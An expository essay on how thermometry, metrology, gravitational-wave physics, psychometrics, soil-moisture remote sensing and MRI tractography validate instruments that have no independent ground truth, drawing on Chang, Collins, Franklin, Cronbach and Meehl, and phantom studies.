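# How scientific fields validate instruments that have no independent ground truth

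## Why an instrument is hard to check when nothing better exists

Scientists usually check a measuring instrument against a better one. An inspector tests a shop's scales with certified weights, which a laboratory has tested against weights it trusts more. But for some quantities, no better instrument exists. Brain scanners, laboratory measurements of the strength of gravity, questionnaires for depression and satellites that estimate soil moisture all lack a *ground truth*, meaning a true value known independently of the instrument under test. Neuroscience, metrology (the science of measurement), psychometrics (the measurement of mental attributes) and remote sensing have each developed ways to test such instruments. Researchers who build tools to read the internal workings of AI models now have a similar problem.

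The makers of the first thermometers faced this problem too. They marked where the liquid in a glass tube stood in melting ice and in boiling water, and divided the distance between the marks into equal degrees. Those degrees represent equal changes in temperature only if the liquid expands evenly as it warms. Checking this requires measuring the liquid's volume at a series of known temperatures, and knowing those temperatures requires a thermometer that one already trusts.

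In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means relating to a law). NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, states the problem in general form. An experimenter wants to measure a quantity X that nobody can observe directly, and so infers it from an observable quantity Y by some law X = f(Y). Testing the form of f would require paired values of X and Y, but the values of X are missing.

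A thermometer's reading depended heavily on the liquid inside it. If mercury, alcohol and water thermometers all agree at 0 and 100 °C, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26 when the mercury one reads 50. The boiling point, used to mark one end of the scale, was also uncertain. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) recounts that in 1776 the best thermometers disagreed by several degrees Fahrenheit about where water boils. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water and then heated it to 112.2 °C before it boiled, explosively.

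De Luc also tried to avoid this circularity. He mixed ice-cold and boiling water in known proportions and calculated the temperature each mixture should have. Equal amounts should come out halfway, which was 40.0 on his scale (boiling water at 80). The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so De Luc chose mercury. But his calculation assumes that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat everywhere on the scale, and in 1808 the chemist John Dalton objected that nobody had established this. Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, while a rival theory in the tradition of Lavoisier implied that they were cooler. Measuring how much heat water takes up at different temperatures would have settled the question, but that measurement requires a thermometer.

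### Regnault's test

In the 1840s the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault asked whether thermometers of one type agree with each other when their maker changes details that ought not to matter. He did not try to prove any thermometer right. Chang calls this test *comparability*, and it assumes only that a real property has one value in a given situation. If two mercury thermometers in the same bath give different readings, at least one of them is wrong, and we can tell this without knowing the true temperature.

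For mercury, Regnault varied the glass. In his results from 1847 the thermometers start together and then drift apart. The table gives the number of degrees by which each one read above (+) or below (−) an air thermometer:

| Air thermometer (°C) | Choisy-le-Roi crystal | Ordinary glass | Green glass | Swedish glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 | +0.40 | −0.20 | +0.30 | +0.15 |
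| 200 | +1.25 | −0.30 | +0.80 | +0.50 |
| 250 | +3.00 | +0.05 | +1.85 | +1.44 |
| 300 | +5.72 | +1.08 | no reading | no reading |
| 350 | +10.50 | +4.00 | no reading | no reading |

Two mercury thermometers differed by 6.5 degrees at the top of the range. Regnault then compared two air thermometers, which measure temperature through the pressure of enclosed air, with one holding only about three quarters as much air as the other. They disagreed by at most 0.29 degrees, near 340 °C. He decided to use only the air thermometer above 100 °C.

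The two results do not carry equal weight. Mercury's failure settles something: "the mercury thermometer" does not define one scale. Air's success settles much less, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose the pressure of the air at temperature T is p₀ × g(T), where p₀ depends on how much air is in the bulb and g is some law that all air obeys. Leaving aside the small expansion of the glass, the thermometer reads

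t = 100 × [p₀g(T) − p₀g(0)] / [p₀g(100) − p₀g(0)].

The p₀ cancels, so two air thermometers will agree at every density whatever shape g has, but the reading equals the true temperature only if g is a straight line. Regnault's comparison could not detect a bend in g, because both instruments would have it. This is the simplest case of a *shared error*, an error that several instruments have in common, so comparing them does not reveal it.

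Regnault had a hint that the choice of gas mattered, since a thermometer filled with sulfuric-acid gas read almost 3 degrees below the air thermometer at about 320 °C. Comparability within a type does not show which of the two gases gives the correct temperature. Chang points out that several types of thermometer might each have passed the comparability test and still disagreed with one another, or no type might have passed, so Regnault was to some extent lucky. His comparisons also stopped at around 340 °C, too low for kilns and furnaces. According to NYU's notes on the next chapter, Chang judged that the main strength of the competing standards for those higher temperatures was that they agreed with each other.

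Regnault's air thermometer used a mercury thermometer to measure the temperature of the air in its thin connecting tubes, even though he had just discredited mercury thermometers. Chang defends him because the tubes held so little air that a wrong reading there had little effect on the result, and because the test checked only whether the final readings agreed, however Regnault had arrived at them. Chang calls this way of working *epistemic iteration*. Investigators start from an unproven standard, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. To measure mercury's freezing point, Henry Cavendish had to assume that mercury keeps contracting regularly all the way down to it. Claude Pouillet later measured the freezing point with an air thermometer, a thermocouple and alcohol thermometers, which converged on about −40 °C. Measurements made the theory of ideal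 gases possible, and the theory eventually gave physicists a reason to treat gas thermometers as close to the true scale.

### Repeatable and wrong

Metrologists have standard terms for what went wrong with mercury and what might have gone wrong with air, most of them from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a body of international standards organisations. In JCGM's *International vocabulary of metrology* (2012), the *true value* of a quantity is a value consistent with the quantity's definition. The quantity an instrument is meant to measure is the *measurand*, and defining it well is a substantial task. The vocabulary calls true values unknowable in practice. An annotation to the entry, JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.11 true quantity value*, gives two reasons: the model behind the measurement may be incorrect, and whoever measures may have made a mistake.

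*Error* is the measured value minus a reference value. *Random error* is the part that varies unpredictably when someone repeats the measurement. *Systematic error* is the part that stays the same or changes predictably.

Suppose a bath is at exactly 37.0 °C and a thermometer gives five readings of it: 39.1, 38.9, 39.0, 39.1 and 38.9. The mean is 39.0 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the random error is small, but the systematic error is +2.0 °C. Taking more readings reduces the uncertainty of the mean, but the mean stays near 39.0. Someone who doesn't already know the true temperature sees only readings that agree closely and can't detect the error from them.

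*Reliability*, the term that psychometricians favour, does not help here. It is the share of the variation in readings that is not random error:

reliability = variance of the real differences / (variance of the real differences + variance of the random error).

If the thermometer measures many baths whose temperatures have a standard deviation of 5 degrees, its reliability is 25 / (25 + 0.01), or 0.9996. The constant 2-degree error doesn't affect this figure, because adding the same amount to every reading doesn't change the variance.

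*Calibration* would find these errors. The operator compares the instrument's readings with the values that a measurement standard supplies, then uses the relation between them to correct later readings, in this example by subtracting 2. The standard must also be calibrated, and so must the standard used to calibrate it. A result has *traceability* if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a reference. Each link adds uncertainty, and the JCGM warns that traceability does not show that no mistakes were made.

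*Validation* instead requires evidence that the instrument measures what people say it measures, well enough for its intended use. In the JCGM's example, a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water may be sound and still need a new validation before anyone uses it on human blood serum.

JCGM's two working groups could not agree on how the next edition should define measurement uncertainty, according to the minutes of its *28th Meeting* (2026). One proposal was "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". For now, the draft keeps the existing definition, which is a number describing the spread of values that one could attribute to the measurand. The bath thermometer example helps show the appeal of "doubt", although the existing definition also includes systematic effects if somebody has thought of them.

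Calibration and traceability both require a trusted standard. Without one, an experimenter has to judge the instrument partly by its readings, and some sociologists of science have argued that this judgement is circular.

### Weber's detectors and the experimenter's regress

Their best-known case is that of Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland who built the first working detectors for gravitational waves, the faint disturbances predicted by Einstein's general theory of relativity. Each detector was a large aluminium bar hanging from a wire in a vacuum, with a stack of lead and rubber to keep out vibration and crystals that turned any shaking of the bar into an electrical signal. Noise could also produce peaks in that signal, so Weber compared two bars in different places and counted the moments when both peaked together. He then shifted one record in time and counted again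 to find how many coincidences chance alone would give. He took the extra coincidences in the unshifted records as his signal.

In 1969 Weber claimed about seven such peaks a day. According to Allan Franklin's *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (2010), this was a thousand times the rate that physicists expected from Einstein's theory. Six other groups looked and found nothing. The argument continued because Weber criticised all six experiments and, according to Feiten's seminar handout *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Weber's own critics found fault with five of them.

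The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed physicists involved in the search for gravitational waves. In *Changing Order* (1985), he describes a circular problem he calls the experimenter's regress. Physicists need a good detector to find out whether gravitational waves of detectable strength reach the Earth. But a good detector is one that gives the correct result, and the correct result depends on whether such waves reach the Earth. A failed replication therefore proves nothing by itself, since the second team may have built a bad detector.

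Collins contrasts this with a type of laser that was also very hard to copy. The circle gave no trouble there, because a working one could vaporise concrete and everybody could see whether it did. Weber's field had no such test, and the physicists told Collins that they had judged each other's work partly by reputation, laboratory size, style of presentation and even nationality. On his account, one group tipped the dispute with a forceful paper meant to end it, and no single result was decisive.

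Franklin, a philosopher of science at the University of Colorado, replies that experimenters can check an apparatus without knowing the answer to the question they built it to answer. *Experiment in Physics* (1998), his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry with Slobodan Perovic, lists ways to do this. Experimenters can point a new spectrometer at hydrogen and see whether the familiar lines appear. They can dissolve a sample in oil and see whether the oil's spectrum shows up, as it must if the instrument works. They can also rule out other explanations one at a time, or argue from the results themselves. A bad telescope might have shown Galileo spurious specks of light near Jupiter, but those specks would hardly have eclipsed one another and obeyed Kepler's third law. Experimenters can also intervene, for instance by injecting fluid into a cell and watching it swell under the microscope,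 or look at the same thing with an instrument that works differently.

Franklin can cite considerable evidence against Weber's claim. The critics exchanged data and analysis programs. Weber preferred a nonlinear method of analysis and blamed the linear one for their failure, so they ran his method on their own data and still found nothing. They also put pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them, but analysis by Weber's method missed such pulses. Weber admitted to a programming error that had produced false coincidences. He also reported coincidences between two detectors whose data turned out to have been recorded four hours apart. By 1975 nearly all physicists had rejected his claim.

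One inference in Collins's argument for the regress is weak because, as Feiten notes, scientists may use reputation as a guide even when perfectly good scientific criteria exist. But Collins has a point about calibration. The critics tested detectors with electrostatic pulses, which show how well a detector finds gravitational waves only if a wave shakes the bar in much the same way. One physicist at the time doubted this, since the pulse pushes on one end of the bar and a wave acts on all of it. Weber instead granted that the linear method was better at finding short pulses, and concluded that real gravitational waves must come in longer ones. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin answers that the case is atypical, because in most experiments nobody has reason to doubt the substitute signal. That is probably true of most physics, but it helps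 little where the measurand is hidden, because there the likeness between the substitute and the real thing is often in doubt.

Weber's procedure found simultaneous events in records made four hours apart, so it was finding something that was not there. Anyone can recognize that error, or the programming error, without a theory of gravitational waves or an answer to the disputed question, which avoids the circularity. Like Regnault's test, though, these checks can expose a bad instrument but not certify a good one. They discredited Weber's evidence, but the case against longer pulses needed a separate search, which Ronald Drever carried out without finding a signal.

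Franklin concedes that no combination of his checks guarantees a correct result. He also reports an episode that fits Collins's account fairly well. In 1976 Weber published a serious reply to a serious accusation, with evidence that his excess did not depend on where he set the threshold for a peak, and no one answered it. Collins denies having said that the critics were irrational or that replication is impossible. The two still disagree about how much of the final verdict came from the checks and how much from a decision to stop arguing, which is a narrower disagreement than either man's reputation suggests.

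Physicists now generally accept that gravitational waves have been detected, and Collins (2016) remarks in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* that they can from now on judge the competence of such experiments by their outcomes. Other instruments still have no accepted result to be checked against. Neuroscientists cannot watch the activity inside a living human brain that a scan is supposed to show, metrologists cannot look up the true strength of gravity, psychometricians cannot observe a person's depression apart from what that person says and does, and remote-sensing scientists cannot dig up a whole region to weigh the water in its soil.

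## Stating what the instrument is supposed to measure

Two instruments can both work properly and still disagree if they measure different things under the same name. The measurand, the quantity an instrument is supposed to measure, therefore needs to be defined before testing starts, because the definition determines which value counts as true. Early thermometer makers had this problem with the boiling point. Water boiled at a much higher temperature after De Luc shook the air out of it, so "the temperature at which water boils" did not specify a single temperature. This ambiguity may have caused some of the disagreement among the thermometers of 1776.

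No definition of a quantity gives every detail. Metrologists call the uncertainty from the missing details *definitional uncertainty*, and according to JCGM it is the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that quantity. Suppose a workshop wants the length of a steel bar about one metre long but doesn't specify a temperature. Steel lengthens by roughly 12 millionths per degree, so the bar is 0.12 mm longer at 25 °C than at 15 °C. A laser that measures to a thousandth of a millimetre can't narrow this range, because every length in it is a true length of the bar under the workshop's definition. If the workshop specifies 20 °C, give or take 0.1 degrees, the range shrinks to 0.0024 mm.

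When the range of true values that fit a definition is negligible compared with the other uncertainties, JCGM lets the quantity be treated as having an "essentially unique" true value. It makes an exception for fundamental constants, which have a single true value. The gravitational constant is one of these, so its definition can't explain why laboratories disagree about its value.

### A probe and a satellite

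Soil moisture has more than one common definition. One is the mass of water in a sample divided by the mass of the soil after drying in an oven at 105 °C. Another is the volume of water divided by the volume of soil. Multiplying the first by the density of the dry soil relative to water gives the second. For example, a soil with 0.20 kg of water per kilogram of dry soil and a dry density of 1,300 kg per cubic metre holds 0.26 cubic metres of water per cubic metre. *Soil Moisture Product Validation Good Practices Protocol* (Montzka, Cosh and colleagues, 2021) uses the volume definition as the common reference for satellites.

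That settles the unit, but not how much soil the measurement covers. A buried probe responds to a few cubic centimetres. NASA's SMAP satellite measures the ground's natural microwave emission from 685 km up, and averages it over a patch about 40 km across, called its footprint. Users can easily miss this because one version of the SMAP data is interpolated onto a 9 km grid, although the footprint is still 40 km.

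The two instruments also differ in depth. Physicists define the penetration depth of a wave as the depth at which its power has fallen to about 37%. For soils that absorb weakly it is

depth = λ√ε′ / (2πε″),

where λ is the wavelength in free space, ε′ governs how much the soil slows the wave and ε″ how much it absorbs. Water raises both. Take ε′ = 4 and ε″ = 0.2 for a dry soil, and 20 and 3 for a wet one (illustrative values). A 21 cm wave, about the length SMAP uses, then penetrates 33 cm of the dry soil and 5 cm of the wet. The layer that the satellite measures gets thinner as the soil gets wetter, while the probe stays where somebody buried it.

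Now suppose a team checks the satellite against one probe. The difference between the two readings splits into two parts:

satellite − probe = (satellite − footprint mean) + (footprint mean − probe).

If we square both sides and average over many days, the cross-term averages to zero, provided the two parts vary independently. The mean squared difference between satellite and probe then equals the satellite's mean squared error plus the mean squared gap between the probe and the footprint. That gap is called *representativeness error*, and it arises even if the probe measures its own spot perfectly, because one spot is a poor sample of a region.

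If the satellite's typical error is 0.035 m³/m³ and the typical gap is 0.040, the team will observe a difference of √(0.035² + 0.040²), or about 0.053. SMAP's accuracy requirement is 0.04, so this satellite would appear to fail even though it meets the requirement.

The gap tends to grow with the area. *Field observations of soil moisture variability across scales* (Famiglietti, Ryu and colleagues, 2008) analysed more than 36,000 ground measurements from Oklahoma and Iowa, over areas from 2.5 m to 50 km across. Slides by Famiglietti on the same data show soil moisture varying more over larger areas. Most footprints with any ground stations have one or two.

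Whether the difference between a soil probe's reading and a satellite's counts as an error depends on how the measurand is defined. If the measurand is the water in the few cubic centimetres around the probe, the probe has no representativeness error. If it is "the soil moisture at this place", with no area given, both values fit the definition, and the difference between them is definitional uncertainty. If it is the soil moisture across the satellite's footprint, the difference is an error in using the probe to represent the footprint, which may be possible to estimate.

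In *Estimating Spatial Sampling Errors in Coarse-Scale Soil Moisture Estimates* (2010), Miralles, Crow and Cosh tried to estimate the representativeness error of a single soil moisture probe without using the rest of its network. They compared the probe with a satellite and a computer model of the land surface. To check the results, they used four American watersheds of 150 to 611 square kilometres, each with 20 or more probes, and treated the average of all the probes as nearly the truth. Their estimates came within about 0.006 m³/m³ of what the full network gave, which is close enough to be useful when the requirement is 0.04 m³/m³. But they had first removed each source's seasonal average, so the method covers only departures from that average and can't detect a constant offset, such as when a probe sits in a hollow that is wetter than its surroundings all year.

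### Defining an attribute by what it predicts

Soil scientists can at least check a moisture reading by digging up a sample and drying it, but psychologists have no comparable check for anxiety. They used to validate a test mainly by correlating it with a *criterion*, some outcome they already cared about. An employer who gives applicants a test with wooden blocks, for example, only wants to know whether the scores predict good work. For an attribute like "compulsive rigidity", the obvious criterion is a psychiatrist's rating, but Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explain why that is unsatisfactory. They imagine a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. The number of dots in a patient's drawing might be just as good or poor a sign of rigidity as the psychiatrist's rating,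 even if the rating is called the criterion.

Cronbach and Meehl instead treat the attribute as a *construct*, something that a theory defines and nobody observes directly. The theory is a set of statements linking the construct to other constructs and to observable behaviour, which they call a *nomological network*. At least some of the statements must be about things people can observe. The investigator assumes that the test measures the construct, derives predictions from the network, and checks them.

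"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives an invented example. Test X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. Perhaps X measures proneness to anxiety, but it could equally measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat. X also correlates 0.45 with how tense a student's fraternity brothers think he is, 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt his thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Average scores are highest for patients with anxiety, followed by patients with depression, people without a diagnosis, and psychopaths, which is a sensible order for a measure of anxiety. X has almost no correlation with social class, career aims or values, which is evidence against the ambition explanation. These near-zero correlations matter as much as the high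 ones, because either explanation could account for the sweating.

Correlations can also be too high. Older children should do better on an intelligence test, but if an item correlates 0.95 with age in a primary school, Cronbach and Meehl would suspect the item of measuring little besides age.

Cronbach and Meehl doubted that a single number could express validity, though correlations can sometimes limit how much of a test's variation could reflect the trait it is meant to measure. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16% of the reliable variation in its scores has nothing to do with creativity, and at most 84% reflects it. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a laboratory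 problem that calls for invention, perhaps at least 36% reflects creativity. This lower limit is uncertain because the test and the laboratory problem might overlap in something other than creativity.

When a prediction fails, the test, the theory, or the experiment may be at fault. Weber's critics faced a similar choice between blaming a detector and doubting the gravitational waves. Cronbach and Meehl call the decision a gamble about where to put the next effort. They set a stricter rule for users than for developers, saying that people should not apply a test until its predictions succeed.

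The network also has to be public. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open attacks on other people and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that persuades the second that a test measures aggressiveness will persuade the first that it doesn't. The probe and the satellite presented the same problem, except that the size of a footprint can be written down. Cronbach and Meehl admit that psychology's networks were sketchy, and that we will know exactly what anxiety is only when we know all the laws that involve it. Ulrich Schimmack of the University of Toronto complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that many researchers use the term "construct validity" but few test a network, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

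### Whether the attribute has to exist

A network of correlations can support a measure that has no real connection to what it is supposed to measure. Among primary-school children, shoe size correlates with vocabulary, reading speed and teachers' judgements of maturity, because all of these rise with age. A careless investigator could cite these correlations as evidence that shoe size measures vocabulary.

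In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) propose that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. This definition rules out shoe size as a measure of vocabulary, however strongly the two correlate, because learning words does not make feet grow. On this view, psychologists should study how the attribute produces answers to the test rather than how it correlates with other attributes.

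A defender of Cronbach and Meehl can answer that a decent network would also have caught the shoes, because it would include a prediction about children of the same age, among whom the correlation would disappear. Their paper also recommends studying the process behind the scores by watching people take the test. If pupils lose marks in a mathematics test because they misread the questions, a low score means something different. But Cronbach and Meehl don't require the attribute to exist and cause the scores, as Borsboom and colleagues do.

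The other reply changes what the word "valid" applies to. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, two influential theorists of testing, hold that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of scores, not to the test itself. Cronbach and Meehl had already written that one validates "only a principle for making inferences". The 2014 American testing standards follow this view and refer to "interpretations of test scores for proposed uses of tests". *Reliability and Validity* (2018) illustrates the reason with an extroversion test made up of items about having a loud voice. Even if the test measures what its makers say it does, an employer would need further evidence before using it to pick good telemarketers.

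Kane has also resisted the demand for causal theories, arguing that causal claims are hard to establish. They are, but that difficulty concerns how to find out whether a test is valid, and Borsboom and colleagues were defining validity itself. Researchers can still gather some evidence for a causal claim by checking whether a model with one common cause fits the pattern of answers, or by interviewing people about how they arrived at their answers. A good fit doesn't prove the causal claim, because other models may fit equally well.

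Much of this dispute is about how to define "validity". But for an instrument with no ground truth, the causal question seems the harder one to set aside. An employer can see whom a test selects and drop it if it is useless, but someone who interprets a score as a measure of a hidden state is already assuming that the state exists and affects the score.

### Fifty-two symptoms

Researchers usually measure depression with one questionnaire or rating scale, add up the points and draw conclusions about depression in general. This assumes that the various scales measure the same thing. The psychologist Eiko Fried compared the contents of seven common scales in *The 52 symptoms of major depression* (2017). Together they covered 52 symptoms. About 40% of these appeared in only one scale, and 12% (about six) appeared in all seven.

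Fried measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of symptoms two scales share divided by the number that appear in either. If one scale has 20 symptoms, another has 16 and they share 9, the index is 9 / (20 + 16 − 9), or 0.33. Identical lists would give 1. The average across the seven scales was 0.36, and individual pairs ranged from 0.26 to 0.61. Fried matched symptoms conservatively and thinks the real differences are probably larger.

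The choice of depression scale can change who takes part in a study. According to Medical Xpress' *The heterogeneous nature of depression* (2016), a brain researcher who recruits with Hamilton's scale, which concentrates on physical symptoms, will get very different participants from one who uses Beck's, which concentrates on thoughts and feelings. Their brain scans could then disagree because the participants differ, even if both scanners work correctly.

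The official diagnosis of depression is broad. According to the British Psychological Society's *Depression*, the American diagnostic manual lists nine symptoms and requires at least one of the two core symptoms and at least four of the other seven. Two patients can both qualify while sharing only one symptom. Fried and a colleague found 1,030 combinations of symptoms among 3,703 depressed patients.

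The scales may still agree about who is more depressed, because scales with little overlap in content can produce highly correlated scores. Mercury and air thermometers contain different substances and still rank most baths in the same order. If one underlying condition causes all 52 symptoms, each scale samples different effects of that condition, and the choice of scale matters about as much as the choice between mercury and air. But there may be no such condition. Sleeplessness might cause fatigue, fatigue might cause poor concentration, and trouble at work might bring on guilt. The symptoms would still tend to rise together, and a total score would still look orderly, but each scale would add up a different list, and "depression severity" would have no single true value. Fried's count is compatible with both possibilities, but it makes it risky to assume the first without saying so.

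### What a definition has to contain

A usable definition names the object, the scale, the conditions and the results that would count against the instrument. For the two cases above, the entries might look like this:

| | Satellite soil moisture | Depression scale |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Volume of water per volume of soil | Either a fixed list of symptoms or one condition that causes them |
| Scale | Average over a 40 km footprint, top 5 cm | One person, over the past two weeks |
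| Conditions | About 6 a.m., when soil and plants are at nearly the same temperature | Whether the patient or a clinician gives the answers, and in which group of patients |
| Would count against it | An error above 0.04 m³/m³ after subtracting the probes' representativeness error | Scores that stay high after patients recover by other evidence, or that are as high in people who are only physically ill |

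In the soil-moisture column, "top 5 cm" describes the probes well, but the depth that the satellite measures varies with the water in the soil, so some definitional uncertainty remains. In the other column, the first entry is the difficult one because a researcher has to choose which of two things the scale measures, and the choice affects what would count as failure. If the scale only records a list of symptoms, it can leave out guilt when guilt isn't on the list, but if it is meant to measure an underlying condition, the researcher has to explain why people who differ in that condition would give different answers.

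Researchers should write the last row before they see the data. Cronbach and Meehl let an investigator revise the definition after a prediction fails, for instance by splitting anxiety into two types. But the revised definition must be tested on new data, because almost any network can be redrawn to fit results it failed to predict.

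## Testing on an object whose true value is known

After defining a measurand, researchers can sometimes build an object that contains a known amount of it and check whether the instrument's reading matches that amount. Medical physicists call such an object a *phantom*. A physical phantom goes into the scanner where the patient would lie. A simulated phantom exists only in a computer, and software calculates the data that a scanner would record from it. In both cases the makers know the true value because they chose it.

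### Salt solutions in a plastic sphere

MRI (magnetic resonance imaging) scanners use radio pulses to tip the magnetisation of hydrogen nuclei, mostly those in the body's water, and record the signal as the nuclei recover. One part of this recovery has a time constant called T1. T1 differs between tissues, so doctors want to use it to distinguish kinds of brain tumour. They have no reference value for the T1 of a tumour inside a patient, but a laboratory can measure the T1 of a salt solution very accurately.

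*A standard system phantom for magnetic resonance imaging* (Stupic, Ainslie and colleagues, 2021) describes a water-filled plastic sphere about the size of a head. Inside it, 57 small spheres sit on a 40 mm grid, each within about 0.1 mm of its intended place, so distortion in the image shows up as displaced spheres. On one scanner with distortion correction switched off, spheres near the edge appeared about 2 mm out of place. Another 14 spheres hold nickel chloride solutions with T1 values from about 20 to 2,000 milliseconds. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology measures these solutions on a separate instrument, whose clock and thermometer it has calibrated against its own standards. The reference values are therefore traceable to those standards, with an uncertainty of about 1.5%.

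*Multi-site, multi-platform comparison of MRI T1 measurement using the system phantom* (Keenan, Gimbutas and colleagues, 2021) reports measurements of two phantoms with known T1 values, which were shipped between sites and scanned on 27 scanners from three manufacturers. Each site measured T1 by a slow method and a fast one. The slow method inverts the magnetisation and records the signal after various waiting times t. If the inversion is perfect, the signal is proportional to |1 − 2e^(−t/T1)|. The T1 values from this method were usually within 10% of the reference values.

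The fast method instead varies the angle α through which the pulse tips the magnetisation. For small angles and rapid pulses the signal is roughly

signal = Mα / (1 + α²T1/2R),

where M is the strength of the magnetisation and R the time between pulses. Suppose the pulses are too weak and tip it by only kα. The same formula still fits the data, with k²T1 in place of T1 and kM in place of M. If k is 0.9, a true T1 of 2,000 ms comes out as 1,620, and the fit looks as good as before. An operator with only a patient's scan would have no reason to suspect anything, whereas an operator with the phantom knows that the answer should have been 2,000.

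On 3-tesla scanners, the fast method read about 15% low on one manufacturer's machines and about 7% high on those of the other two. Keenan and colleagues suspect that uneven pulses caused the errors, but they had no maps of pulse strength to confirm it. Errors of this size could change a diagnosis. In earlier work, slow-growing gliomas had a T1 of 1,355 ± 187 ms, and the much more dangerous glioblastomas had a T1 of 1,863 ± 70 ms. A typical glioblastoma would measure about 1,580 ms on the first manufacturer's scanners, while a slow-growing glioma at the top of its range would measure about 1,650 ms on the others. A single diagnostic threshold therefore would not work for all the scanners.

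The phantom can't show whether T1 readings respond properly to changes in a living body. Functional MRI, which tracks changes in brain activity, has the same problem. Technicians check the stability of those scanners with a ball of gel, which according to *Multi-center QA of ultrahigh-field systems* settles faster than liquid and is less affected by vibration. If the gel's signal drifts, the scanner is at fault, but a steady signal doesn't show whether the scanner and its software would detect real brain activity.

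### Testing the scanner, the software or both

These phantoms mainly test the scanner and the formula that turns its signal into a number. Other instruments depend on much longer chains of processing. Tractography, for example, infers the routes of nerve fibres through the brain from how water diffuses. To test the whole chain, researchers can build an object with artificial fibres, scan it and run the software on the scan. The phantom in *Connectivity-Based Parcellation of the Cortical Mantle Using q-Ball Diffusion Imaging* consists of sheets of hollow fibres from kidney dialysis equipment, submerged in water and stacked so that two bundles cross at right angles. Scanning it tests whether a real scanner and the software together can recognise a crossing.

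But a brain contains far more than one crossing. *D-BRAIN*, which presents a simulated phantom, criticises the widely used FiberCup physical phantom for being much simpler than human wiring and for favouring certain techniques. A simulation can include more complicated routes, and it lets researchers test the software separately by removing the noise or supplying a perfect intermediate result. But it cannot reveal a fault in a real scanner unless the programmers simulated it.

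### Twenty-five bundles in a simulated brain

Water in the brain's white matter diffuses more easily along nerve fibres than across them. A diffusion scan weakens the signal by a factor of e^(−bD), where D is how readily water diffuses in the direction being measured and b is a scanner setting. If b is 1,000 s/mm² and D is 0.0012 mm²/s along the fibres and 0.0003 mm²/s across them, 30% of the signal remains along the fibres and 74% across them. Software uses many such measurements to estimate the fibre directions in each *voxel*, one of the small cubes that make up the image. To trace a path, it starts at a point, takes a short step in the local direction, looks up the direction there and steps again. The resulting path is a *streamline*, and a group of streamlines joining the same two regions is a *bundle*.

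Maier-Hein, Neher and colleagues (2017), in *The challenge of mapping the human connectome based on diffusion tractography*, report a competition from 2015 that tested this procedure on a simulated brain. The organisers ran tractography on an unusually good scan of a real person, and a radiologist picked out 25 major bundles, which together filled 71% of the white matter. After smoothing the bundles, the organisers simulated an ordinary clinical scan of them, including noise, distortion and head movement. Twenty research groups submitted 96 reconstructions, with these average scores:

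| Score | What it counts | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Valid bundles | True bundles with at least one correct streamline | 21 of 25 |
| Invalid bundles | Bundles joining regions that have no connection | 88 |
| Valid streamlines | Share of all streamlines that belong to a true bundle | 54% |
| Overlap | Share of a true bundle's volume that correct streamlines reach | 36% |
| Overreach | Volume they enter outside the bundle, relative to the bundle's volume | 29% |

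The first score is generous, since a single streamline is enough for a bundle to count as found. The second can look terrible or good, depending on what it is compared with. The 25 bundles have 50 ends, which allow 1,275 possible connections (counting those from a region to itself), of which 1,250 are false. A submission with 88 invalid bundles therefore leaves out 93% of the false connections, but only about one in five of the bundles it contains is real.

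Consulting several groups would not have helped much, because more than half of the submissions agreed on 64 bundles, 41 of which did not exist in the phantom. Some false bundles appeared in 81% to 95% of submissions, and several of these resembled tracts that anatomists have described or disputed in real brains. One was the inferior fronto-occipital fasciculus, a long route between the front and back of the brain, which the organisers had left out and the software assembled from parts of two other bundles. Tractography can therefore produce this tract when it is absent, so finding it in a patient's scan is weak evidence that it is there, though the result doesn't show that real brains lack it. The submissions shared an error, as Regnault's air thermometers would all have shared the bend in the gas law, but here the true answer was known.

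### Why perfect directions did not help

To check whether the simulated scan was too noisy or too coarse, Maier-Hein and colleagues gave two tractography programs the true fibre directions, without noise, in voxels from 2 mm down to 0.5 mm wide. Average overlap rose to 76%, and between 71% and 82% of streamlines were valid. But the reconstructions still contained 102 invalid bundles on average, and never fewer than 73.

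The explanation is geometric. Suppose one bundle runs from A to A′ and another from B to B′, and partway along they run side by side through a narrow passage. Every voxel in the passage has the same single direction, whichever bundle its fibres belong to. A streamline that enters from A can leave towards A′ or B′, and both routes follow the local directions perfectly. If n bundles share the passage, there are n² routes through it, not counting those that turn back, and only n are real. The simulated brain had six bundles converging in the left temporal lobe, which gives 36 routes, 30 of them false.

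Within a voxel, too, two bundles that cross can produce the same pattern of diffusion as two that touch and bend away from each other. A scanner with smaller voxels may separate some of these cases, but it can't show which fibres continue where if they really do run parallel. That requires other information, such as findings from dissection or a property that distinguishes one bundle's fibres from another's. In supplementary tests, the anatomical constraints available at the time did not improve on the competition's entries.

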